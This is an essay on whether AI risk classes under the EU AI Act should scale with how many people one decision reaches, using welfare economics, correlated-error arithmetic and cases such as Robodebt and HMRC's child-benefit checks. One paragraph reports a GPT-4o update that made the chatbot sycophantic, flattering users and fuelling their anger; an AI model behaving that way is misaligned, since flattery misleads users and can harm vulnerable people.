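# Should AI risk classification scale with the number of people a single decision touches?

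## What it means for risk to grow with the number of people

AI risk classification sorts AI systems into legal categories, called risk classes, according to the harm they could do. The class determines what the maker of a system or model has to test and document, who has to supervise it in use, and whether anyone may sell it at all. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has four classes. According to *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, the Act bans uses with unacceptable risk, regulates high-risk uses tightly, imposes transparency duties on limited-risk uses and leaves minimal-risk uses largely alone. Most AI carries few duties or none. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Risk levels*, a German regulator's guide to the Act, includes email spam filters and computer games among its examples.

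Once a system is classed as high-risk, its provider, meaning the company that develops it or has it developed, must manage risks, check the quality of the system's data, keep technical documentation, arrange for human oversight and make the system robust and secure. The maker of a spam filter has none of these duties. The duties do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety law.

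The Act leaves it partly open whether the number of people affected should help decide the risk class. *Article 3* (European Commission online edition) defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a million wrongful benefit refusals might count as one extremely severe harm or a million moderate ones. The European Parliament's draft (reproduced by Digital Policy Alert) also defined "significant risk", partly by the ability to affect "a plurality of persons", but the final list of definitions does not include that term. However, *Article 7* (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the European Commission to weigh several criteria when it considers adding a use to the high-risk list, including how widely people use the system, whether the harm can affect multiple persons and how easily someone could reverse the outcome. The definition of "systemic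 risk", a term the Act reserves for the most capable general-purpose models, also mentions their "reach".

### Users, reach and errors that coincide

"Number of people" can mean how many people use a system, how many one decision or update affects, or the degree to which errors affect people together. The third meaning concerns correlated errors, which occur together more often than independent errors would. It is not a head count, which is one reason discussions tend to omit it. Below, "reach" means the number of people one decision, update or system affects, and a figure for reach means little unless the reader knows which of these it describes.

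Recruitment software can reach a vast number of people even though each rejection affects only one. Workday sells such software to employers, and applicants are suing it in California for age discrimination. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the company's court filings put the number of applications rejected using its tools at 1.1 billion. Many of those applications must have come from the same people, and a rejection need not be an error. These numbers also don't show whether the mistakes share a cause. The first named plaintiff alleges that he was rejected from more than 100 positions at companies that used the screening tools, as HR Dive reports. If the tools misjudged him for the same reason each time, that is close to one error repeated a hundred times, but if the employers' tools behaved differently, it may be a hundred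 separate judgments. Workday argued that the effect of its tools could vary from client to client, but the court did not accept this as a reason to stop applicants from suing collectively.

A change to a benefits formula works differently, because one decision reaches everyone whose entitlement the formula computes. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government ran a debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt. The scheme took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the fortnightly figure with what the person had reported. Someone with irregular earnings could easily appear to have under-reported. The government had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on the averaging alone, and it unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth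 of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, but a learned model in the same position would reach as many people.

A faulty rule can reach many people gradually. Income apportionment, an Australian method of calculating benefit debts that was separate from Robodebt, was also unlawful. Klapdor's *Miscalculation* reports an official estimate that it could affect 5.3 million debts held by 2.9 million people, far more people than Robodebt reached. Those debts built up over more than thirty years, and in Klapdor's hypothetical example the false overpayment is A$62.70 over four weeks.

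A single decision to update a chatbot can reach nearly everyone who uses it. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which made it sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good, and that it began a full rollback on 28 April. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Everyone who talked to the updated model met the same fault. A shared fault can harm many people at once, but how many it actually hurts depends on what they were using the system for. Flattery may do far more harm to someone in a mental health crisis than to someone planning a holiday.

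### One million assessments

Suppose an office assesses one million people in a month, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrongful denial. The expected number of wrongful denials is 1,000. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, so if every wrongful denial does equal harm, the office's expected harm is 1,000 times the harm of one, whether or not the errors coincide.

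If the errors are independent, like the slips of many clerks working separately, they are separate failures, and the number of wrongful denials will be between 900 and 1,100 in about 998 months out of 1,000. Suppose instead that all the errors share one cause, a fault that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any month and wrongly denies everybody when it does. This is a joint failure, meaning one fault that harms many people at about the same time. The office would wrongly deny a million people at once every 83 years on average, and nobody in the other months. The long-run average is still 1,000 wrongful denials a month.

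Most real offices will be somewhere in between, and a correlation coefficient measures where. Write N for the number of people, p for each person's chance of an error, and r for the correlation between any two people's errors. When r is 0, an error in one person's case gives no information about anyone else's, and when r is 1, everybody shares the same fate. The variance of the number of errors, which is the average squared distance from the expected number, is

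Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)r]

The formula comes from adding up two kinds of term. Each person contributes p(1−p), and there are N people. Each ordered pair of people contributes a covariance of r × p(1−p), and there are N(N−1) such pairs. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a rough measure of how far a typical month strays from the average:

| Correlation between any two people's errors | Expected wrongful denials | Standard deviation |
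|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 1,000 | about 32 |
| r = 0.01 | 1,000 | 3,161 |
| r = 1 | 1,000 | 31,607 |

With a million people, raising the correlation between errors from 0 to 0.01 multiplies the standard deviation of the number of errors by 100, while raising it from 0.01 to 1 multiplies it by only another 10. A correlation of 0.01 has such a large effect because a million people form close to a trillion pairs. In an office with 100 clients, the same correlation would roughly double the variance, and probably nobody would notice. In this example, greater reach therefore raises the expected number of errors and also makes a faint correlation matter.

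Offices with the same r can have very different patterns of error. Suppose two offices both have r = 0.01, an average of 1,000 wrongful denials a month and a standard deviation of 3,161. Office A makes no errors in ten months out of eleven, and in the eleventh it wrongly denies about 11,000 people. Office B's errors are independent in 99 months out of 100. In the remaining month, its decisions are either all correct or, with a 1 in 1,000 chance, all wrongful denials, so it wrongly denies every client about once in 100,000 months. A regulator might well want to treat the two offices differently.

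Actual failures also tend to come in clusters, which a single r for every pair of people doesn't show. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a British case, which again involved data matching rather than AI. In 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, suspended child benefit for claimants whose travel records suggested that they had left the country. It had dropped an early check of payroll records that, in a pilot, had removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. By October it had opened 23,794 enquiries, many into eligible families. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Ireland, over the land border, appeared in the matched data to have emigrated. The errors in their cases were strongly correlated with each other, and presumably much less with an error about a family in Cornwall. Dropping the check also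 raised the chance of an error, so a real change of process can change both p and r, whereas the example of the invented office holds p fixed.

### The same average, spread wider

Economists have a stricter test than variance for whether one risk is more bunched than another. Moving some of the probability in a distribution of possible losses outwards, towards both very small and very large losses, without changing the average produces a mean-preserving spread of the original. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) calls the spread-out distribution "more catastrophic". Formally, a distribution of losses d is more catastrophic than d′ if E[f(d)] ≤ E[f(d′)] for every concave function f, meaning one whose graph is straight or bends downwards.

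An equivalent test is easier to picture when the two averages are equal. It compares the expected excess, meaning the expected number of losses beyond a chosen threshold. The more catastrophic distribution has an expected excess at least as large at every threshold. With a threshold of 2,000 wrongful denials, the office with independent errors has an expected excess of practically zero. The office that wrongly denies either everyone or no one has an expected excess of 998, because it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding the threshold by 998,000. Rheinberger and Treich make the same comparison in general terms, between N independent yes-or-no losses and N times one yes-or-no loss, and the second is always more catastrophic. They write about deaths, but the mathematics also applies to denied benefits.

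A spread always has a larger variance than the original, but, as Rheinberger and Treich point out, a distribution with a larger variance is not always a spread. The criterion therefore leaves some pairs of risks unranked, including offices A and B. Office A has the larger expected excess over 5,000 denials and office B has the larger expected excess over 20,000, so neither distribution is a spread of the other. Even someone who knew the probabilities perfectly might therefore be unable to rank AI systems on a single scale of "how catastrophic" without also judging which sizes of failure matter most.

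### In proportion, or more than in proportion

If the office grows to two million clients with the same error rate, the expected number of wrongful denials doubles to 2,000, whether or not the errors are independent. Risk therefore rises in proportion to reach if every person counts equally, and that is a reason to let reach influence the risk class.

A regulator could go further and count a joint failure for more than its expected harm. A catastrophe-averse regulator, one who prefers the less spread-out of two risks with the same average, would do this. Under equal counting, a million denials at once are exactly 1,000 times as bad as 1,000 denials, and the 1 in 1,000 chance cancels this out. With extra weight, the two no longer cancel. For example, if the badness of k denials in a month grew as k to the power 1.2, the office where cases all fail together would count for about four times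 as much as the office with independent errors. The exponent here is arbitrary, and a regulator would have to defend whichever one they used.

The intuition that deaths in a single event deserve extra weight is common. Austria held two days of national mourning after 155 people died in a train accident at Kaprun, but people celebrated a decline in road deaths that included a year with 552 of them. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson uses this contrast to ask whether 155 deaths in one accident are really worse than 155 deaths in a hundred accidents, a question that people's different reactions do not settle.

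Two complications are easy to confuse with extra weight. First, a joint failure might hurt each person more, for instance because a million appeals arrive at an office with staff for a thousand. The expected harm itself is then higher, so counting only expected harm would capture the difference without any special weighting. Second, all this arithmetic requires harms whose sizes can be added. The project description *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* identifies a puzzle: the word "risk" implies quantification, but the AI Act applies it to fundamental rights, which bring in a qualitative perspective.

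There are four main views on what a risk class should track. The first is that regulators should count only expected harm, which puts the office with independent errors and the office with one shared fate in the same class. The second is that large joint failures deserve extra weight, so the office with one shared fate belongs in a stricter class even though its expected harm is no greater. The third, which is closer to the EU's high-risk list, is that the class should depend on how badly a decision can go for each person it touches, however many people there are. The fourth is that the danger lies in many institutions depending on the same systems, and that regulators should address this dependence directly because they can miss it when they assess one system at a time.

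## The case for counting expected harm and nothing more

On the first view, a system's risk classification should rise in proportion to the number of people it reaches, regardless of how correlated its errors are. A larger office may well need stricter supervision than a smaller one, but the office with independent errors needs the same amount as the office whose decisions are all right or all wrong together.

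Government agencies already value safety in roughly this way. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, an analyst estimates how many deaths a rule would prevent on average and multiplies that number by the value of a statistical life. *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction* (Adler, Hammitt and Treich, 2013) defines this value as the change in wealth that would compensate someone for a small change in their risk of dying, divided by the change in risk. For someone who wants $1,420 to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the value is $14.2 million, which is also the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). Richer people tend to demand more, but Adler and colleagues note that agencies almost always use one figure for everybody.

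Suppose a system gives each of ten million people a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 100, and preventing them is worth $1.42 billion. The value is the same if the system instead has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all ten million and otherwise kills nobody. Rheinberger and Treich point out that standard cost-benefit analysis includes no premium for removing the more catastrophic of two risks with equal expected deaths.

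This method can still give great weight to widespread risks. Mary Rice, a Harvard pulmonologist quoted by GBH (2026), says that small reductions in air pollution across millions of people produce very large savings, and that people often cite benefits of more than 30 times the costs for the US Clean Air Act. However, the method needs estimates that officials are willing to use. In January 2026 GBH reported that the US Environmental Protection Agency had stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules on fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain. The agency says it still considers those benefits, but it continues to put a dollar value on the costs to industry, and the legal scholar Richard Revesz argues that benefits without a dollar value are easier to ignore. An AI regulator would probably find valuation harder, since there is no agreed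 dollar value for a wrongful arrest or a discriminatory rejection.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known theoretical support for adding up individual prospects comes from the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Harsanyi started from expected utility theory, which measures how good each outcome is with a number, its utility, and ranks risky prospects by their probability-weighted average utility. He assumed that both each individual's good and the overall moral ranking of prospects follow this theory.

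A further assumption connects the two. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) calls this Ex-Ante Pareto, where "ex ante" means before anyone knows how things turn out. Together, these assumptions imply that a prospect's overall value is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with equal weights if everyone counts equally.

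The irrelevance of correlation then follows from a basic fact about averages. Write u₁ to u_N for the utilities of N people. Then

E[u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N] = E[u₁] + E[u₂] + … + E[u_N]

This equation holds however strongly the utilities are correlated. Each term on the right depends only on one person's chances, so the total is the same whether or not others suffer at the same time.

The conclusion about correlation doesn't need the whole theorem. A client of either office has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrongful denial. If clients care only about their own cases, the two offices are equally good for everyone, and applying Ex-Ante Pareto in both directions makes them equally good overall. This argument avoids a famous objection by the economist Amartya Sen. According to the summary posted in the discussion of *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, Sen objected that Harsanyi never connected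 the utilities in the theorem, which represent preferences between gambles, with well-being. Sen may be right that utilitarianism doesn't follow, but the step from equal chances to equal value would still hold.

Mongin and Pivato (2018) emphasise a different problem. Harsanyi's results do not carry over well from a setting where the probabilities are given to one where each person has their own beliefs about them, which economists usually treat as the standard case. This seems serious for AI. If half of an office's clients think a shared fault is nearly impossible and the other half think it likely, they might all approve of the same system for incompatible reasons, and it is not obvious that a regulator should defer to them. The arithmetic for the two offices avoids this problem only because it takes the probabilities as given.

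### Two people and a coin

Someone can reject utilitarianism and still think that correlation adds nothing. Rheinberger and Treich show this with an example from the economist Peter Diamond, which compares three cases of a fair coin toss involving two people. In the first, both live or both die, depending on the toss. In the second, exactly one dies, and the coin decides which. In the third, the same person dies however the coin lands. Survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, and the expected number of deaths is one in every case.

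A utilitarian rule adds up expected utilities. A prioritarian rule gives more weight to benefits for people who are worse off, by applying a function to utilities that rises more slowly as utility increases. The table uses the square root.

| Case | Utilitarian | Ex ante prioritarian | Ex post prioritarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both live or both die | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| One dies, chosen by the coin | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
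| The same person always dies | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ex ante version takes the square root of each person's expected utility and adds the results. When both people have an expected utility of ½, the total is √½ + √½, or about 1.41. When one person is sure to live and the other is sure to die, the total is √1 + √0 = 1. The ex post version takes the square root of each person's actual utility, adds the results, and averages the totals over heads and tails. If the coin decides whether both live or both die, the total is 2 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages to 1. If exactly one dies, the total is 1 every time.

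All three rules rank the shared fate and the coin that picks one victim as equally bad. The only case that any of them ranks differently is the one where the same person always dies, because it is unfair to give someone no chance. A regulator might well care about that. An ex ante prioritarian would object that Robodebt's false debts tended to fall on people with irregular earnings, but would have no further objection to the errors happening together. Some other welfare rules do rank joint losses as worse, but these conflict with Ex-Ante Pareto.

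### Who could complain?

The view's most persuasive argument probably comes from that conflict. If the first office's errors began to share a single cause next month, each client's chance of a wrongful denial would still be 1 in 1,000. It is hard to see how any client could complain that the change had made them worse off, and if no individual has a complaint, it is unclear on whose behalf a regulator would object.

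A regulator that gives extra weight to harms that occur together may also have to choose an option that raises every client's risk. Suppose again that the badness of k denials in a month grows as k to the power 1.2. The regulator should then prefer independent errors to a shared fault, even if each client's chance of a wrongful denial rose from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000 as a result. Every client who cared only about their own case would vote against this, and over the long run the office would wrongly deny three times as many people.

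People care about one another's survival as well as their own. A defender of extra weight could cite this, but it doesn't always count against correlation. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Rheinberger and Treich quote, imagined a family of four who must fly and can choose among four planes, one of which is defective, without knowing which. Each person has a 1 in 4 chance of dying whatever they do. If they split up, one of them is certain to die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a 3 in 4 chance that everyone survives, and otherwise none of them is left to grieve. Schelling thought society should encourage them to take the same plane.

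The US President and Vice President, by contrast, do not travel together, because one crash could kill both. Traveling separately makes neither of them safer, but it protects the country, which needs one of them alive. In both examples, correlation matters because of a further consequence, grief in one and a leaderless government in the other, and an analyst can add that consequence to the expected harm like any other. The same goes for any harm that rises faster than the number of people affected. Including such harms makes the view more plausible but less informative in practice, because a real joint failure may seldom have the same expected harm as the separate failures it replaces.

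### What the public prefers

If most people strongly preferred to avoid large accidents, a democratic regulator might have reason to give them extra weight whatever the theory implied. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed the studies in which people make hypothetical choices about risks to other people's lives. Of the 19 results in their table, 13 show a preference for the more catastrophic risk, 3 show catastrophe aversion and 3 are mixed.

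The study closest to public policy concerned the London Underground. In 1995 Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Only 20% said yes, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. When asked how to spend a fixed safety budget, 23% preferred to prevent large accidents.

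This is good evidence that the public does not demand extra weight for joint failures, but not that it counts only expected harm. The expected-harm view implies that the single accident and the separate ones are equally bad, and at most 13% of the respondents can have thought so. The majority would count a joint failure for less than its expected harm. In a study of road accidents, Rheinberger estimated that the badness of an accident grew as the number of deaths to the power 0.84, so six deaths together would count for only about 4.5 times as much as one. Advocates of counting only expected harm have to explain away this preference too.

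Some of the results also have little to do with correlation. In one problem by Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin, a health officer must divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. Sharing it equally leaves everyone with a 10% chance of dying, while giving it all to the 50 northerners leaves them with a 5% chance and the 50 southerners with 15%. All but one of the 53 subjects chose to share it equally. Rheinberger and Treich count this as acceptance of catastrophe because equal shares produce a more spread-out distribution of deaths. But the difference is tiny, with a variance of 9 for equal shares and 8.75 for the alternative. The subjects were surely reacting to the unfairness of leaving out the southerners, since their answers about which option was fairer matched their choices almost perfectly.

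The wording of a question can reverse which option most people choose. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people and asked subjects to choose between two programmes. Under one, 400 people would certainly die, while the other carried a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. When the question described the outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble. When it described the same outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain option. James Druckman later gave subjects both descriptions at once, and 43% chose the certain option, about halfway between the results for the separate wordings.

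The type of risk and who is asked also matter. A study of electricity generation, which included nuclear accidents, found catastrophe aversion. So did a study of 22 senior French administrators, though their responsibility for local safety may have influenced their answers. In Sweden, members of the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each, while about 40% of public administrators wanted to prioritise large accidents, about 40% small ones, and the rest had no preference. It isn't clear whether people would see AI failures as more like car accidents or more like nuclear accidents.

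The evidence also has other limits. All these choices about lives were hypothetical, the researchers usually told people to ignore the costs, and few people have practice at thinking like a social planner. Most of the problems involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are weak evidence about failures that reach millions. Rheinberger and Treich also discuss the possibility that people become numb to large numbers. If they do, some of the apparent acceptance of catastrophe comes from failing to imagine its scale. Adler and colleagues likewise report that the public does not support a higher value of a statistical life for catastrophic risks, but two of the three studies they cite for this are also in Rheinberger and Treich's table, so their report adds little independent support.

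It is especially risky to assume that these findings apply to AI. When Rheinberger questioned subjects after the experiment, they said that a planner should answer for many small accidents, but they attributed rare large ones to chance. A faulty update to an AI system is a large failure that begins with a company's identifiable decision, so people might judge it quite differently from a train crash.

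### One machine, or all of them

Designers of AI systems have their own reason to count only expected harm, because they make the same choice many times. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Thoma (2022) asks on whose behalf a machine makes risky choices, and calls this the moral proxy problem. The machine might act for an individual, such as the owner of a self-driving car, or for someone who controls many machines, such as a designer or a regulator.

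In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The second choice saves more lives in expectation, 1.5 against 1, but many people would choose the first, and this seems neither irrational nor immoral. If the machine should choose as a thoughtful human coordinator would, it should be able to choose cautiously too.

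There is a case for making caution the default when a designer doesn't know what a user would want. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, are less sure, because excessive caution also deprives people of the chance of a better outcome. Either way, the machine's attitude to risk would depend on the people it serves and would not have to be neutral.

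A designer, by contrast, sets one rule for many such choices. Suppose there are 100, with independent outcomes. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average. Thoma puts the chance that the second policy saves fewer than 100 at less than 0.5%. Insisting on the safe option then looks unreasonable. Thoma concludes that a designer who sees all the choices together should make the machine risk neutral in each, so that it maximises the expected number of lives saved. Designers usually aim for something like this already, since they program or train machines to maximise the expected value of a specified objective.

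Thoma does not claim that the designer's perspective should always take priority. Cars programmed from that perspective will sometimes save nobody when they could have saved someone for certain, and their owners may have to live with choices they would never have made. Companies and governments would also settle questions about risk that drivers and doctors used to settle for themselves. But an AI risk class applies to a whole system, not to one user's copy of it, so a regulator who assigns the class is in something like the designer's position.

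The argument depends heavily on independence, which Thoma explicitly assumes. Yet designers control many choices at once precisely because they install the same program in many machines, and machines that run the same program are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose there is some chance that the 100 rescues share a hidden cause, for example a map error, so that they all succeed or all fail, with equal probability:

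| How the 100 risky rescues are related | Expected lives saved | Chance of saving fewer than 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 150 | 0.04% |
| 10% chance that all share one outcome | 150 | 5% |
| All certain to share one outcome | 150 | 50% |

When the rescues always share one outcome, the designer faces the same choice as the single coordinator but with larger numbers, between saving 100 lives for certain and an even chance of saving 300 or none. Repetition doesn't reduce the risk of doing worse than the safe option. In the intermediate case it does, but only up to a point. With 10,000 rescues instead of 100, that risk would still be 5%, because more cases can't average out a cause they all share.

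The same thing happens with money. Clatterbuck and colleagues observe that many people would refuse a single coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails, but would accept 100 of them. With 100 separate tosses, the chance of losing money overall is about 7%. If one toss settles all 100 bets, there is a 50% chance of losing $75,000. They add that automated systems are often correlated with one another, as in sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-speed trading.

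Correlation can also make a bad result far worse while leaving a good result likely. In Thoma's other main example, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. Staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing that person, and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Over 100,000 independent cases, staying in lane kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200, with only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250. But suppose the deaths from changing lanes all depend on one fault in how the cars judge speed, while the risks of staying in lane remain independent. Changing lanes then has a 99.9% chance of killing nobody and a 0.1% chance of killing 200,000 people. It is still almost certain to turn out better than staying in lane. A risk-neutral designer would change lanes despite the possible disaster. The appeal to repetition made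 this choice look obvious when the cases were independent, but I doubt it gives anyone much reason to agree with the designer here.

The argument from repetition therefore fails when errors within a system are strongly correlated, although it may still partly hold for a regulator looking across many systems. Suppose 100 offices each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per month of a fault that wrongly denies all their clients. If the faults are unrelated, the regulator should expect about 12 office-wide failures in a decade, give or take three or four, and the total harm is fairly predictable even though each office's is not. If all 100 offices rely on the same faulty model, the expected number of denials is unchanged, but there is about an 11% chance that every office will fail together during the decade and an 89% chance that none will. Someone who still ranks these two arrangements as equal has to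 rely on the argument that each client faces the same chance of wrongful denial in both.

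## The case for giving large joint failures extra weight

The second view is that large joint failures deserve extra weight even when every client faces an equal chance of harm. In most surveys, the public disagrees, so supporters of this view need an argument that doesn't depend on popularity.

### Scoring a failure by its size

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney defined the idea precisely in 1980. In Stefánsson's restatement, (p, k) is a risk that kills k people with probability p and otherwise kills nobody, and it is more catastrophic than (p′, k′) if pk = p′k′ and k is larger than k′. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is therefore more catastrophic than one certain death. Keeney held the expected number of deaths fixed because otherwise someone might prefer one risk to another just because it kills fewer people on average. Stefánsson thinks the definition is plausible only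 if "deaths" can stand for any kind of loss, since some losses destabilise a society far more than others.

A regulator can use Keeney's definition to rank risks, but not to measure how much worse one is than another. One common measure scores d losses as d to the power g, with g above 1, and averages the scores over all possible outcomes. With g = 1.2 and a million clients, the office with independent errors scores about 4,000 every month. The office with one shared fault scores about 15.8 million in a month with the fault and zero in other months. Its average is 15,800, about four times as high.

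For a large office, that factor of four hardly depends on the number of clients. It equals (1/p) to the power g − 1, here 1,000 to the power 0.2. In an office with 100 clients, the factor is about 2.5. On this measure, the extra weight on a shared fault rises with reach and then levels off, although the scores themselves keep rising faster than the number of clients.

The factor depends on what the regulator treats as one failure. If it scores each year's denials together instead of each month's, the joint failure counts for about 2.4 times as much as the separate ones. If it scores each fault by the number of people that fault hurts, every independent error scores 1, the monthly total is 1,000, and the joint failure counts for about 16 times as much. Stefánsson raises a similar problem with another definition of catastrophe. Under that definition, 155 road deaths might be one catastrophic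 outcome if they all follow from a higher speed limit, but many ordinary outcomes if no single decision caused them. Scoring by cause seems the most natural choice for AI, but someone then has to decide whether two errors have the same cause.

The choice of formula matters even more. Rheinberger and Treich describe a criterion that adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the expected loss. With a multiple of 2, the joint failure counts for about 60 times as much as the separate ones. Squaring the number of denials instead makes it count for about 1,000 times as much. These formulas all give extra weight to the same fault in the same office, and Keeney's definition doesn't favour any of them.

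### Two hundred million deaths

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives an example in which extra weight seems hard to reject. Rheinberger and Treich quote his three environmental problems, each with 200 expected deaths. The first has a one in a million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third will certainly kill 200. Sunstein would deal with the first problem first. With g = 1.2, the power rule gives scores of about 9,100, 660 and 580, so it also ranks the first problem highest.

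Sunstein argues that losing 200 million people, about two-thirds of the US population when he wrote, would do much more than a million times as much harm to society as losing 200 people. He also fears that governments would in practice put the risk of such a loss last, because people neglect very unlikely harms.

This is a good reason to put the first problem first, but it may not be a reason for extra weight. If two-thirds of a country died, the survivors would probably lose their hospitals, courts and food supply as well, and an estimate of expected harm should already include those losses. To test the second view itself, we would have to imagine 200 million deaths that do no more damage per death than the 200, which is almost impossible. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner ran into the same difficulty when he put a price on human extinction. He valued each life at $28 million, a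 figure set high to reflect the horror of extinction, and multiplied it by 12 billion people to get $336 quadrillion. It is not obvious how much of that total reflects deaths happening together and how much reflects the end of humanity.

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2014) gives a different reason to distrust simple multiplication. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for projects, such as a dam, that are too small to change the whole economy. Averting a global catastrophe could cost or save so much that it changes how much everything else is worth. In one example with three possible catastrophes, averting the first has by far the greatest benefit relative to its cost, yet the best policy is to avert only the second and third. The model maximises expected welfare, so it doesn't give joint losses any special weight. The argument also applies only to losses on the scale of a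 whole economy, which few AI systems that need a risk class could plausibly cause.

A smaller example avoids the collapse of society. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, compares three risks to a group of 1,000 people, each with one expected death:

| Risk to 1,000 people | Expected deaths | Score with g = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying | 1 | about 1.1 |
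| A 1 in 10 chance that each then faces a 1 in 100 chance | 1 | about 1.6 |
| A 1 in 1,000 chance that all die | 1 | about 4.0 |

The middle risk resembles many worries about AI. A drug or a model might have a hidden flaw that puts everyone who uses it in more danger, though most of them would still come to no harm. Under the power rule, this counts as only slightly worse than independent risks.

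Linnerooth-Buyer points out that someone could dislike the second and third risks out of aversion to large numbers of deaths or out of aversion to a collective fate, in which one coin toss decides for the whole group and nobody spins "his own wheel of fortune". Aversion to large numbers of deaths is open to the moral objection that it gives each life more weight when many are lost together. The power rule does this, because each victim of a million-person failure counts for about 16 times as much as someone harmed alone. Aversion to a collective fate avoids the objection, but it would support a rule about control or consent, and it doesn't imply any exponent.

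### A rule that multiplies

The economists Antoine Bommier and Stéphane Zuber proposed a welfare rule that starts from how well each person fares, not from a count of losses. Rheinberger and Treich set it out. For each way things could turn out, the rule gives the value

(1/ε)[1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂)…(1 − εu_N)]

and it then averages these values by their probabilities. Here u₁ to u_N are the utilities of N people, and ε is a number the regulator chooses, small enough that εu is always below 1. A positive ε makes the rule catastrophe-averse and a negative one does the reverse. As ε approaches zero, the rule approaches simple addition.

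Diamond's coin shows how the rule works, again with a utility of 1 for survival and 0 for death. With ε at 0.5, the value is 1.5 if both people live, 1 if one lives and 0 if neither does. The average is therefore 0.75 when a single toss decides whether both live or both die, and 1 when exactly one dies. The first survivor adds 1 and the second only 0.5, so the rule treats losing the last survivor as the worst loss.

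In a large population, each further survivor adds less value than the one before. With ε = 0.5, ten survivors out of a million would be worth almost as much as a million survivors, 1.998 against 2, which is absurd, so the regulator has to make ε tiny. Suppose it sets ε at one in a million for the benefits office, and gives a correct decision a utility of 1 and a wrongful denial a utility of 0. The expected loss is then about 368 for independent errors and 632 for the shared fault, so the joint failure counts for 1.7 times as much. The rule has a clearer basis in individual welfare than the power score, but its result depends just as heavily on a number the regulator has to choose.

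### Overruling everybody

All these rules can overrule what every affected person wants, as when a regulator triples each client's risk to avoid a shared fault. The economist Marc Fleurbaey answers this kind of objection in *Assessing Risky Social Situations* (2010), where he argues that people's advance agreement deserves less respect when it depends on not knowing who will lose. A regulator may know that about 1,000 clients will lose this month even though no client knows which ones. Each of the 1,000 would withdraw their agreement if they knew now what they will soon learn. Fleurbaey thinks an evaluator who can foresee the pattern of outcomes should judge that pattern.

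This is a serious reply, but Fleurbaey's own rule doesn't support catastrophe aversion. The rule scores each possible outcome by the utility level that would be equally good if everyone had it, then averages the scores. If the rule uses square roots to give priority to the worse off, one survivor out of two is as good as both people having a utility of ¼, because √¼ is halfway between √0 (death) and √1 (survival). The value is therefore 0.25 if exactly one person always dies. It is 0.5 if both live or both die with equal probability, since the two people are equal either way, so the rule ranks the shared fate higher. It also ranks the office with one shared fault slightly higher, at 0.999 against 0.998. Anyone who uses this reply to defend extra weight still has to explain why concentrated harm is worse than harm that singles out an unlucky few.

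### People with nothing at stake

Rheinberger and Treich report a further objection, that under rules of this kind the verdict on a policy can depend on people the policy doesn't affect. Suppose a regulator must choose between harming ten people for certain and taking a 1% chance of harming 900. With g = 1.2 the scores are about 16 and 35, so the regulator should harm the ten. Suppose also that 10,000 other people will suffer the same harm whatever the regulator does, and that the regulator counts everybody together. The two options then add about 76 and 69 to the total score, so the regulator should now take the gamble.

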